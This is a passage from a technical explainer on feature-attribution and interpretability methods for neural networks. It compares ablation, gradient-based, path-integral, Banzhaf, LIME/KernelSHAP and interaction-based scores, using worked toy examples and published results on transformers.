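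Gong and colleagues first remove a chosen set of components, then rank the others by how much their ablation effects grow. This growth reflects all the interactions between a component and the removed set, so the analyst doesn't have to compute each one separately. In the researchers' test on 141 heads, a randomly chosen backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation and 50% for guessing. The method requires the analyst to know which components to remove first. When the researchers started with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%.

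Aghilar and colleagues avoided that choice by testing all 1,024 subsets of ten heads in the same task. The strongest redundancy was between the duplicate-token and induction heads, which both respond to repeated tokens. They also found that some heads had little effect when removed alone but contributed substantially in combination with others.

The sum of the single losses can be larger or smaller than the joint loss, so a mismatch alone does not show redundancy. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) treats non-additivity under group removal as the sign of redundancy. That inference holds only if the joint loss is larger than the sum of the single losses. In an AND, the joint loss is smaller than the sum, because removing any one input already destroys the whole effect.

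### Restoring instead of removing

Another method starts with every component missing and restores one at a time. The score of i is v({i}), which is only its independent effect. Restoration gives every member of a larger set a weight of 0, whereas removal gives it a weight of 1.

| Function, all inputs at 1 | Output change | Removal scores | Restoration scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 AND x2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
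| x1 OR x2 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| x1 + x2 | 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| study room | 5 | 5, 2, 2, 0 | 3, 0, 0, 0 |

With two inputs, the average of an input's two scores is its Shapley value. This does not hold for larger sets. In the study room, for example, the averages are 4, 1, 1 and 0, which sum to 6.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections in a circuit by comparing removal with restoration. They label a connection AND if only removal detects it, OR if only restoration does, and ADDER if both do. Most circuit-finding methods rely on removal and therefore tend to miss OR connections. A greedy search, which discards connections one by one, usually keeps only one of a pair of OR connections. It discards the first because the second still works, then keeps the second because it has become essential. The order of the search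 determines which one it keeps.

Chen and colleagues tested the labels on GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did considerably more. Removing a single OR connection did little damage, but this is weak confirmation because they chose the OR connections partly for their small effect when removed singly. Deleting whole circuits gave stronger evidence. Circuits found with both procedures did more damage when deleted than equally large circuits found by removal alone. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally good at reproducing the model's behaviour on their own, and Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as largely theoretical. The labels also depend on the two procedures selecting similar numbers of connections. If one selects many more,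 ADDER connections end up labelled as AND or OR.

### Giving interactions their own scores

MacLeod and colleagues propose to stop forcing joint effects into scores for single inputs. They split the output into its average over a reference distribution, a term for each input, a term for each pair and so on. For two inputs drawn independently, the pair term is

f(x, y) − average with x replaced − average with y replaced + average with both replaced.

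This is the Harsanyi dividend with averages in place of a fixed baseline. If the inputs are correlated in the reference data, the formula changes so that the pair term excludes their usual tendency to occur together. For f = x·y, the formula subtracts their covariance.

For the smoke alarm with coin-flip replacements, the average output is 3/4. Each tripped detector adds 1/4, and the pair term is −1/4, which brings the total to 1. Each detector's removal score is 0 because its own 1/4 and the pair term of −1/4 cancel.

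The proposal makes explanations longer, since twenty inputs have 190 pairs and more than a million subsets. It also doesn't specify how to divide a pair's term if someone still wants one number per input. For a group of components, MacLeod and colleagues suggest a check that takes less computation. They compare the loss from removing the whole group with the sum of the losses from removing each component alone. A difference proves that components interact, but doesn't identify which ones. If the two are equal, the components may still interact, because interactions can cancel. In the longer term, they are interested in monitoring AI systems, where a new interaction between familiar components might be a sign that the model is behaving differently than it did under supervision.

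### What a removal score gets right

Removal scores are still correct. The study-room output would fall by 5 without the book and by 2 without the desk. Someone who wants to know which single failure would do the most damage, or whether correcting one field of a loan application would reverse a refusal, needs a removal score rather than a Shapley value, which for the desk is 0.67.

Each removal score measures the effect of removing the book, the desk or the lamp while the other two objects stay in place, so the scores should not be read as shares of the total effect. If effects are measured from the full scene instead of the empty one, the removal scores of 5, 2 and 2 are the independent effects of removing each object. Each pair of removals also has an interaction effect of −2, because the losses overlap, and the triple has one of +2. The total effect of removing all three objects is therefore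 9 − 6 + 2 = 5. Measured this way, the removal scores are correct, but the explanation leaves out the interaction effects.

An incomplete list of this kind is often good enough for finding circuits. Rushing and Nanda note that the analyst only has to decide whether a component matters, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. If the model only partly compensates for the removal of an important head, that head will usually still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, as are components whose removal is fully compensated for. Scores of zero don't show that all the zero-scoring components can be removed together. In the smoke alarm example, that would mean removing both detectors.

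The counterfactual also depends on how one removes the component. Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that no real text produces, and Rushing and Nanda found that zeroing distorted the normalisation more than the alternatives did. An ablation score therefore measures the effect of replacing one component alone with a particular substitute.

When a component is completely redundant, removing it changes nothing because another takes over. Rushing and Nanda ask whether such a component was irrelevant, or important but compensated for. McGrath and colleagues suggest turning to theories of actual causality, which philosophers and computer scientists developed partly for such cases. These theories can count the first smoke detector as a cause because it would have made the difference if the second had not gone off. This supports calling the detector involved, but it does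 not determine how much of the alarm to credit to it.

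## Gradients that miss or miscount joint effects

Removing inputs one at a time takes one run of the model per input, which adds up quickly for an image with thousands of pixels. Gradient methods get every score from a single backward pass, the computation that training also uses to find how the output responds to each number in the network. The simplest of them, Gradient×Input, multiplies each input by the slope of the output at the actual input:

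a(i) = x(i) · ∂f/∂x(i).

The slope is the rate at which the output changes when input i alone moves slightly. Multiplying the slope by x(i) gives the score, which estimates how far the output would fall if input i went to 0 and the slope stayed constant. The implied baseline is therefore zero, and the scores should sum to f(x) − f(0), as they do for a linear function. When interactions make the slopes change, the estimate can be too high or too low.

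### One copy for every factor

For a single product term, c·x1^k1·x2^k2 and so on, with a baseline of zero, Gradient×Input gives each input x(i) a score of k(i) times the term. Differentiating by x(i) brings down the exponent k(i) and lowers the power by one, and multiplying by x(i) restores the power. The scores therefore add up to k times the term, where k is the sum of the exponents, or the term's total degree.

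| Function | Input | Output change | Gradient×Input | Occlusion-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1·x2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| x1²·x2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| x1² | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| x1 + x2 − x1·x2 | 1, 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

When every exponent is 1, Gradient×Input agrees with Occlusion-1, as it did in the study room. With higher exponents, the two differ. The row for x1² shows that Gradient×Input can double an independent effect, which Occlusion-1 never does. An input that does not appear in a term has an exponent of zero there, so Gradient×Input never credits an input outside the set.

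The last row shows the opposite error. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) rises from 0 to 1 as x1 goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x1 = 2 the slope is 0, so the score is 0, even though x1 caused the whole output change of 1. This problem, called saturation, also occurs with joint effects. The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2) is a smoke alarm built from one ReLU unit, and both of its slopes are 0 when both detectors are tripped.

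For smooth functions, missing an effect and counting it too often are the same fault. The function 1 − e^(−x), for example, levels off at 1, and its Taylor series around zero is x − x²/2 + x³/6 − … Gradient×Input multiplies these terms by 1, 2, 3 and so on, which turns the sum into x·e^(−x). At x = 5, the output has changed by 0.993 from its value at zero, but the score is only 0.034. Gradient×Input counts every term after the first too often, but the terms alternate in sign and nearly cancel.

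The scores do sum to the output change in a ReLU network without biases (constants added inside its units). Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, so the network behaves like a function of degree one. This no longer holds when the network has biases. In 1 − ReLU(1 − x1) at x1 = 2, the whole output comes from the constant 1, which receives no score because it is not an input.

### Two readings of one verdict

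Gradient×Input passes on complete allocation in the table of fourteen methods only because Deng and colleagues expand the function around the actual input for this method, instead of around the baseline. For x1·x2 at (1, 1), that choice changes every effect:

| Expanded around | x1 alone | x2 alone | x1 and x2 together | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the baseline (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| the input (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

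Seen from the input, the scores of 1 and 1 are the two independent effects, and the omitted interaction effect of −1 is the approximation error. Even on this reading, the "yes" for complete allocation is generous, because no input receives the −1.

Relative to the baseline, the scores count the single interaction effect twice. The method then covers every term but fails complete allocation, so its marks on these two criteria are swapped.

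Both readings describe the same surplus of 1. Comparing methods requires the baseline reading, because the table uses it for Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value. The other reading suits someone who only wants to know how the output responds to small changes near the actual input, where there is no total to divide. One reading suggests adding the missing higher-order terms, and the other suggests dividing each term by its degree.

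### Normalisation cancels the total

Transformers contain two components that are far from degree one. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) found them by computing Gradient×Input scores for the numbers entering and leaving each component and checking whether the two sums agreed. If every component conserves the sum, the scores of the model's inputs add up to its output.

LayerNorm does not conserve it. This operation subtracts the mean of a group of activations and divides by their spread:

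y(i) = (x(i) − mean) / √(ε + variance),

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Without ε, doubling every x(i) doubles the numerator and the denominator, so y stays the same. The model's output therefore has a slope of zero in the direction that scales all the x(i) together. That slope is the sum of x(i)·∂f/∂x(i), which is also the sum of the Gradient×Input scores. The scores entering LayerNorm must add up to zero, however large the output is.

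With the constant included, Ali and colleagues derive

sum of scores before LayerNorm = (1 − variance/(ε + variance)) · sum of scores after it.

For a variance of 1 and an ε of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 survives.

A simplified version without the centring step shows the effect on individual scores. Let f = x1/√(ε + x1² + x2²), with ε negligible, x1 = 3 and x2 = 4. The output is 3/5 = 0.6, but the Gradient×Input scores are 0.384 and −0.384, which sum to 0. Individual scores can still be large, so a heat map of them may look normal.

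### Attention counts a token by several routes

An attention head computes a weighted average of token vectors for each position. To get the weights, it scores the match between that position's token, called the query, and every token in the sequence, then applies a softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A token therefore affects the result both through its vector, which is averaged, and through the weights, which also depend on the query.

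Ali and colleagues write x for the tokens, y(j) for the head's output at position j and q for the matching scores, and obtain

sum of scores of tokens and queries = sum of scores of the outputs + 2 · Σ Cov_j(q, x) · ∂f/∂y(j),

where the sum runs over positions j and Cov_j is the covariance under the attention weights at j. The factor 2 appears because one covariance term reaches the tokens through the matching scores and an equal one reaches the queries. Ali and colleagues state the equation for centred inputs, but both extra terms in their general derivation equal this covariance anyway. Since the matching scores depend on the tokens, the covariance is rarely zero. It can have either sign, so a head may get too much credit or too little.

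The routes are easy to see in a head whose tokens are single numbers. In this example, the query is 1, the two tokens are 1 and −1, and each matching score is the query times the token. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 0.76.

| Input | Credit as a token averaged | Credit through the weights | Gradient×Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| token with value 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 1.09 |
| token with value −1 | −0.12 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
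| query | 0 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| total | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.60 |

The scores add up to more than twice the output.

### Holding the weights fixed

Ali and colleagues repair both components by treating the attention weights and LayerNorm's divisor as constants when they compute the explanation. This makes both operations linear, and Gradient×Input conserves the sum through a linear operation. In code, the change means adding a few "detach" calls, which stop the backward pass at those values. With it, an explanation took 0.012 seconds on average, compared with 0.017 for plain Gradient×Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

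Ali and colleagues first plotted the sum of the scores against the model's output for a film-review classifier and a digit classifier. With the repair, the sums closely matched the outputs, apart from small gaps that they attributed to biases. Plain Gradient×Input did much worse, and on the digits its sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

They then tested the ranking by starting from an empty input, restoring tokens or other parts from the highest score to the lowest, and tracking the probability of the correct class. A larger area under the resulting probability curve means the top-ranked parts restored the prediction sooner. The table gives results for two sets of film reviews (SST-2 and IMDB), tweets labelled by emotion, and molecules (BACE).

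| Order of restoring | SST-2 | IMDB | Tweets | BACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.516 | 0.624 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| attention weights fixed | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| LayerNorm divisor fixed | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| both fixed | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Fixing both the attention weights and LayerNorm beat plain Gradient×Input on all nine datasets, and also in a second test that removed the lowest-scoring parts first. Most of the gain comes from fixing LayerNorm, as expected given how much credit it destroys. Fixing the attention weights alone made the ranking slightly worse on IMDB and BACE. These curves depend only on the order of the scores, so doubling every score would not change them. The evidence that the totals are correct comes from the first plot, and neither experiment tests how the repaired method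 divides a joint effect.

The repair restores the total by giving no credit for setting the weights. In the toy attention head, it keeps only the first column of credit, so the query scores 0, even though setting the query to 0 would give both tokens equal weight and reduce the output from 0.76 to 0. In the toy normalisation example, x1 gets the full 0.6 and x2 gets nothing, although the output would be 1 without x2. In an ordinary transformer, the query token is usually also one of the tokens averaged, so it can still receive credit in that role.

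### Later rules for transformers

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) had already taken a different approach, which keeps both routes and divides the credit between them. The paper proves that its backward rule preserves the total credit through an addition but generally not through a matrix multiplication, where the rule gives each factor credit for the whole product. It then rescales the two factors' scores so that together they match the credit that arrived. For a simple product, each factor gets half.

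Chefer and colleagues apply the same rescaling to skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Without rescaling, the credits have the right sum but can be very large. If 101 and −100 add up to 1, the rule assigns credits of 101 and −100. Rescaling by absolute size turns them into about 0.50 and 0.50, which is more stable but no longer shows that the second number lowered the result. They then multiply the credit in the attention maps by gradients and discard negative values, so the credit conserved inside the network is not conserved in the final scores.

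*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) also passes credit through the softmax and the product of queries and keys, where Ali and colleagues had cut it off. Achtibat and colleagues report more faithful explanations than earlier methods on Llama 2, Mixtral 8x7B, Flan-T5 and vision transformers. Their rule for products splits credit equally between two factors, so an input's share can depend on how the network groups the multiplication, even when the function is the same. A network can compute x1·x2·x3 as (x1·x2)·x3 or as x1·(x2·x3). With all inputs at 1, the rule gives x1, x2 and x3 shares of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 in the first case, and 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in the second. Both sets of shares add up to the full output.

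*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) raises this objection to AttnLRP. It also reports that skipping the softmax, as Ali and colleagues do, brings the scores closer to those from removing one input at a time. That result supports the simpler rule only if the goal is to match removal scores, which count a joint effect more than once.

The MLP layers also need a correction. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of the rules from Ali and colleagues did not cover the activation functions in these layers. GELU, one such function, returns 0.84 for an input of 1 but has a slope of 1.08 there, so Gradient×Input turns 0.84 of credit at the output into 1.08 at the input. The usual remedy is to pass each unit's credit back through the activation function unchanged.

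Credit can also go to something the explanation leaves out. Some transformers encode token order by adding a position vector to each word vector. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting LRP* that the scores fall short of the total if an explanation drops the position's share. Suppose a component of the word vector is 3, the position adds 1, and the sum receives a credit of 8. Splitting the credit in proportion gives 6 to the word and 2 to the position, so a method that reports only the word loses the 2. Ali and colleagues had defined the input as the combined vector, so their test could not show this loss.

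Many newer models, including the Llama family, instead encode position by rotating queries and keys in every layer. A method that holds the attention weights fixed passes no credit through these rotations, so Bakish and colleagues build on AttnLRP and collect the positional credit layer by layer. They report better results than AttnLRP on text and images. Their propagation rules conserve total credit, but each token's final score adds up only its positive credits. A token with credits of 3 and −1 therefore scores 3 instead of 2, and the final scores no longer sum to the output.

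The methods described in 2026 papers differ in what they hold fixed and how they treat biases. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes a recent method, DAVE, that still holds the attention weights and normalisation statistics fixed, and another, AttnLRP, that does not hold the weights fixed. It also notes that biases and the small constants that stabilise divisions absorb part of the credit. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) follows AttnLRP in leaving out the bias term, on the grounds that it carries no information about the specific input. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead gives weights and biases their own scores. This conserves the sum over inputs and parameters together, so the input scores alone no longer have to add up to the output.

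### Averaging the slope along a path

Integrated Gradients avoids component-by-component rules. It measures the slope at every point on the straight line from the baseline b to the input x, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

a(i) = (x(i) − b(i)) · average of ∂f/∂x(i) at b + α(x − b), for α from 0 to 1.

As α increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum of each input's distance times its slope. Integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(b), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The total is therefore exact for any smooth function, and it stays exact if the function has isolated kinks along the line, as in a ReLU network.

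The same calculation shows how the method divides a single Taylor term. At a fraction α of the way along the line, every distance is α times its full size. For a term of degree k, input i's slope times its full distance is then k(i)·α^(k−1) times the term. The average of α^(k−1) for α between 0 and 1 is 1/k, so the input receives k(i)/k of the term. This is the Gradient×Input score divided by the degree, which is the correction needed under the baseline reading. The shares sum to 1, and inputs outside the term receive nothing from it.

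For x1·x2 at (1, 1), each input now scores 1/2, as does each detector in the smoke alarm example. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the correct score of 1.

The path does not have to be a straight line. Sarpong and Commey list alternatives that adapt the path to the model, move through blurred versions of an image or follow a generative model. For all of them, the fundamental theorem guarantees that the attributions add up to the change in output, but the path affects how that change is divided among the inputs. If x1 moves from 0 to 1 before x2 starts, x1·x2 stays at 0 until x2 moves, so x2 gets all the credit. Averaging over both orders restores the equal split, and with more inputs the average over all orders is the Shapley value.

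### When the sum misses by a little, or a lot

Software cannot measure the slope at every point, so it samples. For x1·x2, both slopes equal α. A left-hand rule with ten steps samples them at α = 0, 0.1, ..., 0.9, where they average 0.45. Each input therefore scores 0.45, and the scores sum to 0.9 instead of 1. With m steps the sum is 1 − 1/m, so a hundred steps give 0.99. Sampling the middle of each step gives exactly 1 here.

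The error is larger for interactions among many inputs, because a high-degree term rises mostly near the end of the path. For the product of ten inputs, all at 1, ten left-hand steps give a total of only 0.57 instead of 1, while ten midpoint steps give 0.96. More steps close the gap, but each requires another forward and backward pass. The shortfall is a calculation error, since the method as defined allocates every term completely. Deng and colleagues measured the 0.12% error on a polynomial of degree two, a very easy case, so it is of little use for estimating how many steps a large network needs.

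Normalisation is a much harder case. For the earlier function f = x1/√(ε + x1² + x2²) at (3, 4), with ε = 0.00001 and a baseline of zero, the output jumps from 0 to almost 0.6 within the first 1% of the path and barely changes afterwards. Fifty midpoint samples miss nearly all of the jump and give a total of about 0.005. Fifty left-hand samples include the extremely steep starting point and give about 19.

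With exact integration, the scores are 3.31 for x1 and −2.71 for x2. They sum correctly to 0.6, but each is several times larger in magnitude than the output. Their magnitudes also grow as ε shrinks, although ε has almost no influence on the output at (3, 4). A vector of zeros is therefore a risky baseline for a model that normalises its input first. A baseline with activations of ordinary size avoids the steep region near zero.

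The baseline also determines which inputs can receive a score. If x(i) equals b(i), the distance is zero and so is the score. With a black image as the baseline, every black pixel scores 0, even if the classifier recognises a dark shape against a light background. In the function (1 − x1)·x2 with x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the output is 1 only because x1 is 0, yet a zero baseline gives x2 all the credit. Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value also give x2 all the credit, because x1 already equals its baseline value and replacing it changes nothing. Expected Gradients averages over many baselines, some of which are not black at a given black pixel, so that pixel can receive credit. Its scores then explain the change from the average output over those baselines rather than the change from the output for a black image.

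## Linear fits, Banzhaf values and scores for pairs

Integrated Gradients averages slopes along a path, the Shapley value averages marginal contributions over orders, and both produce scores that sum to the output change. Not every average does. The Banzhaf value, which goes back to Lionel Penrose's 1946 work on voting power, averages an input's marginal contribution over all sets of the other inputs and counts every set equally:

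B(i) = Σ [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)] / 2^(n−1),

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i. In effect, a fair coin flip decides whether each of the other inputs is already there when i arrives. In a random order, by contrast, i is as likely to arrive first or last as at any other point, so the Shapley value puts more weight on nearly empty and nearly full sets. With ten inputs, i arrives last in one order out of ten, but nine coin flips all come up heads only once in 512 tries.

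### Shares that shrink as the set grows

If an effect occurs only when all k members of a set S are present, adding one member triggers it only if the other k − 1 are already there, which happens with probability 1/2^(k−1). The Banzhaf value therefore gives each member 1/2^(k−1) of the effect and gives inputs outside S nothing. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2025) prove the same formula in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*. The Banzhaf value avoids unrelated allocation, but the members' shares sum to k/2^(k−1) of the effect, which is the whole effect only when k is 1 or 2.

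| Members of the set | Share of each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 4 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 5/16 |
| 10 | 1/512 | about 2% |

In the study room, the book scores 3.5, the desk and the lamp 0.5 each, and the window 0. The total is 4.5 instead of 5 because the scores leave out half a point of the 2-point interaction effect.

The total can also be too large. Suppose the output is 1 when at least two of three inputs are present, and 0 otherwise. Each pair has an effect of +1 and the triple has an effect of −2. The Banzhaf value allocates the three pair effects in full but only three quarters of the −2, so the scores sum to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, although the output changes by only 1 between no inputs and all three.

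### Fitting a line to random masks

Banzhaf values also turn up in a popular procedure that never mentions them. A mask is a choice of which inputs to keep. The analyst runs the model on many random masks, records the outputs, and fits a linear formula to them:

g(z) = c0 + c1·z1 + … + cn·zn,

where z(i) is 1 if the mask keeps input i and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficients then serve as attribution scores.

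Suppose every mask is equally likely and the fit minimises the average squared error over all of them. The z(i) are then independent, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Independence makes each coefficient the same as in a regression on that input alone, which is the covariance of v and z(i) divided by the variance of z(i). Since z(i) is either 0 or 1, this ratio is the average output with the input minus the average output without it, which is the Banzhaf value.

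For the three-way AND, x1·x2·x3 with all inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, the average output is 1/4 when the first input is present and 0 when it is absent. Each coefficient is therefore 1/4. The average output over all eight masks is 1/8, and the masks keep 1.5 inputs on average. The intercept c0 is therefore 1/8 − 3/8 = −1/4. With all three inputs present, the fitted output is −1/4 + 3/4 = 1/2, but the model returns 1.

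In this example, the coefficients sum to 3/4, but the output changes by 1. The fitted line also has an intercept of −1/4 instead of 0, which lowers the fitted output by another 1/4. Adding the intercept to the explanation would move the total further from 1, down to 1/2.

The fit also worsens quickly as the set grows. A linear formula explains k/(2^k − 1) of the variance of a k-way AND, which is 67% for two inputs, 43% for three and about 1% for ten.

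### How the weights on the masks change the scores

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, fits a linear formula in this way but gives more weight to masks that resemble the original input. It also penalises complicated formulas, so that the explanation includes only a few inputs. Tang and colleagues exclude LIME on the grounds that it does not decompose into Taylor terms. That is true when the penalty selects inputs. However, a weighted fit without this penalty, on fixed masks, has coefficients that are linear in the model's outputs, so one can compute the shares w(i,S).

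The calculation is easiest if each additional missing input multiplies a mask's weight by the same factor. This is equivalent to keeping each input independently with some probability p above 1/2. Each member of a k-member set then gets p^(k−1) of the set's effect, and the shares sum to k·p^(k−1). If each missing input cuts the weight to a quarter, p is 0.8. In the three-way AND, each input then scores 0.64, the scores sum to 1.92, and the fitted output at the full input rises from 0.5 to 0.896. Weighting nearby masks more heavily therefore improves the prediction at the full input, where accuracy matters most for LIME, but increases the surplus in the scores.

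In the extreme case, only the full input and the n masks with one input missing carry weight. The formula has n + 1 constants and passes through all n + 1 points, so its coefficients are the Occlusion-1 scores. An analyst can move LIME's scores anywhere between Banzhaf values and Occlusion-1 scores by changing how fast the weight falls with distance. No single setting allocates every effect completely, since a pair needs p = 0.5 and a triple needs p = 0.577.

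With either kind of coin, an unused input gets a coefficient of exactly zero because its coin flip is independent of the output. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that, with enough samples, the default tabular version of LIME ignores the coordinates that a linear model does not use. The paper also shows that LIME can produce misleading artefacts for models that divide the input space into regions, such as decision trees.

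The choice of masks can break this guarantee even without sampling error. For x1·x2 with an unused third input, a linear fit to the seven masks that keep at least one input, all weighted equally, gives coefficients of 0.625, 0.625 and 0.125. Leaving out the empty mask makes the three variables slightly dependent on one another, so including the unused input helps the linear fit approximate the nonlinear product.

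KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper on SHAP, makes two changes. It forces the formula to match the model exactly on the empty and the full mask, which guarantees completeness. It also weights a mask that keeps s of n inputs in proportion to

(n − 1) / [C(n,s) · s · (n − s)],

where C(n,s) is the number of masks of that size. With these weights, the coefficients are the Shapley values. In the study room, the two changes have different effects:

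| Fit over the sixteen masks | book | desk | lamp | window | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| equal weights | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| equal weights, exact at both ends | 3.625 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.125 | 5 |
| KernelSHAP | 3.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 5 |
| full scene and single removals only | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 9 |

The second row has the correct total only because the fit spreads the missing half point evenly over all four objects, including the window. Forcing the sum to be correct without changing the weights fixes the incomplete total but gives credit to uninvolved inputs.

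### Noise in the scores of unused inputs

In practice the analyst samples a few hundred or a few thousand masks instead of running all of them. Even if the model is deterministic, a linear formula can't reproduce the interaction effects, and the part it misses acts as noise in the regression. If the window happens to be present slightly more often in masks where the formula predicts too little, it will get a positive coefficient.

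With equal weights, the standard error of an unused input's coefficient is about 2σ/√m, where σ is the typical size of the prediction error and m is the number of masks. In the study room, σ is 0.5, so with 100 masks the window's score would typically be about 0.1 away from zero, a fifth of the desk's score of 0.5. With 1,000 masks, this falls to about 0.03. If the model had no interactions, the line would fit perfectly and the window would score zero once the masks were varied enough to determine the coefficients.

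Running each sampled mask once with the window and once without it avoids this problem, because the output never changes and the estimate is exactly zero. But every input needs its own pairs of runs, whereas a regression uses each run to estimate all the coefficients at once. Another remedy is the LASSO, a regression that penalises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values and sets small coefficients to exactly zero. It also shrinks the coefficients of inputs that do matter, so the total moves further from the output change.

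### Masked regression for language models

A regression on masks requires no access to a model's internals, so it suits language models that companies offer only as a service. In 2024 Cohen-Wang and colleagues used it in ContextCite to find which parts of a supplied text a model's answer relied on. They removed random parts of the text, recorded the probability of the original answer each time, and fitted a sparse linear formula to these measurements.

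In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how much faithfulness such formulas lose by leaving out interactions. They tested four tasks with between 60 and 512 inputs each: film reviews, questions about Wikipedia articles, questions about paragraphs that call for numerical reasoning, and images with captions. The models included DistilBERT, two 8-billion-parameter Llama models and CLIP. For the Llama models, the output was the perplexity of the original answer, which measures how improbable that answer becomes when parts of the text are missing. Faithfulness was measured as R², the share of the variance in the output that a formula predicted on 1,000 new random masks.

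On average, a formula with interaction terms was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO. The LASSO also stopped improving as the number of masks grew, while the formula with interaction terms kept improving. This plateau would be expected if the missing accuracy comes from interactions, because a linear model can't represent them no matter how much data it is fitted to. For the three-way AND, adding a term for every pair raises the explained variance from 3/7 to 6/7, and adding the triple raises it to 1.

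The right terms are hard to find because 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs and about 75 million sets of five. *SPEX* (2025) searches for a small number of large terms without listing all the candidates. It uses Fourier terms, which depend on whether an odd or even number of a set's members are missing, instead of the AND terms that Harsanyi dividends measure. One reason is that Fourier terms are less sensitive to noise. The dividend of a ten-member set adds and subtracts 1,024 outputs, so independent errors in those outputs produce an error 32 times as large in the dividend. A Fourier term averages outputs, which reduces the error.

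According to Butler and colleagues, SPEX still needs about 20,000 runs to find interactions among up to five of 100 inputs. Their method, ProxySPEX, trains gradient-boosted decision trees to predict the language model's output from the mask, then computes the Fourier terms from the trees without running the language model again. About 200 terms were enough to preserve the faithfulness of the full set. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with roughly a tenth of the runs, but at the largest setting in the comparison it still takes 16,384 runs for a text of 256 words.

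The method relies on the observation that when a big set has a large Fourier term, its subsets usually do too. In 20 samples from each of two tasks, more than 80% of the subsets with one fewer member also had terms among the largest. But a subset can have a large term without having an effect of its own. In a three-way AND, no single input or pair has an effect alone, yet the Fourier terms for every single input, every pair and the triple are equally large.

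Fourier terms also make joint effects of many inputs hard to find. A ten-way AND consists of 1,024 terms of size 1/1,024 each, and its effect appears under only one random mask in 1,024. The AND may determine the model's output on the unmasked text and still contribute almost nothing to R².

R² is therefore a poor guide to whether scores divide an effect correctly. Butler and colleagues left SHAP out of their comparison because the earlier work on SPEX had found that its R² was below zero, which means that a constant would have predicted the outputs better. The three-way AND shows how this happens to scores that allocate everything correctly:

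| Inputs present | Model's output | Equal-weight fit | Shapley values as a formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

Over the eight masks, the equal-weight fit has an R² of 0.43 and the Shapley values have an R² of −0.90. Shapley values are meant to explain the difference between the all-zeros and all-ones masks. They are exact at those two masks but wrong at the ones in between, which make up most random masks. The equal-weight fit predicts better but leaves a quarter of the effect unassigned.

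A formula with interaction terms can serve both purposes, because simple conversions turn its terms into Shapley or Banzhaf values. The Shapley values then sum exactly to the change in the fitted formula, so any gap between their sum and the change in the model's output comes from the formula's error at the two ends. Butler and colleagues also used the interaction terms to choose which inputs to remove. Removing the inputs that ProxySPEX selected changed the output over 20% more than removing those the LASSO selected, which is more direct evidence that the interactions affect the model's output.

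### Scores for pairs

Some methods report a score for every input and every pair instead of converting interactions back into scores for single inputs. These scores can also count an effect more than once. The oldest such method, the Shapley interaction index, comes from cooperative game theory. To score a pair, it treats the two inputs as one block in a random order and measures their interaction, on average, given the inputs that came earlier. In the three-way AND, this interaction is 1 if the third input is already present and 0 otherwise. The third input comes before the block half of the time, so each pair scores 1/2. Each single input gets its Shapley value of 1/3. The scores for the three inputs and three pairs add up to 2.5, although the output changes by only 1.

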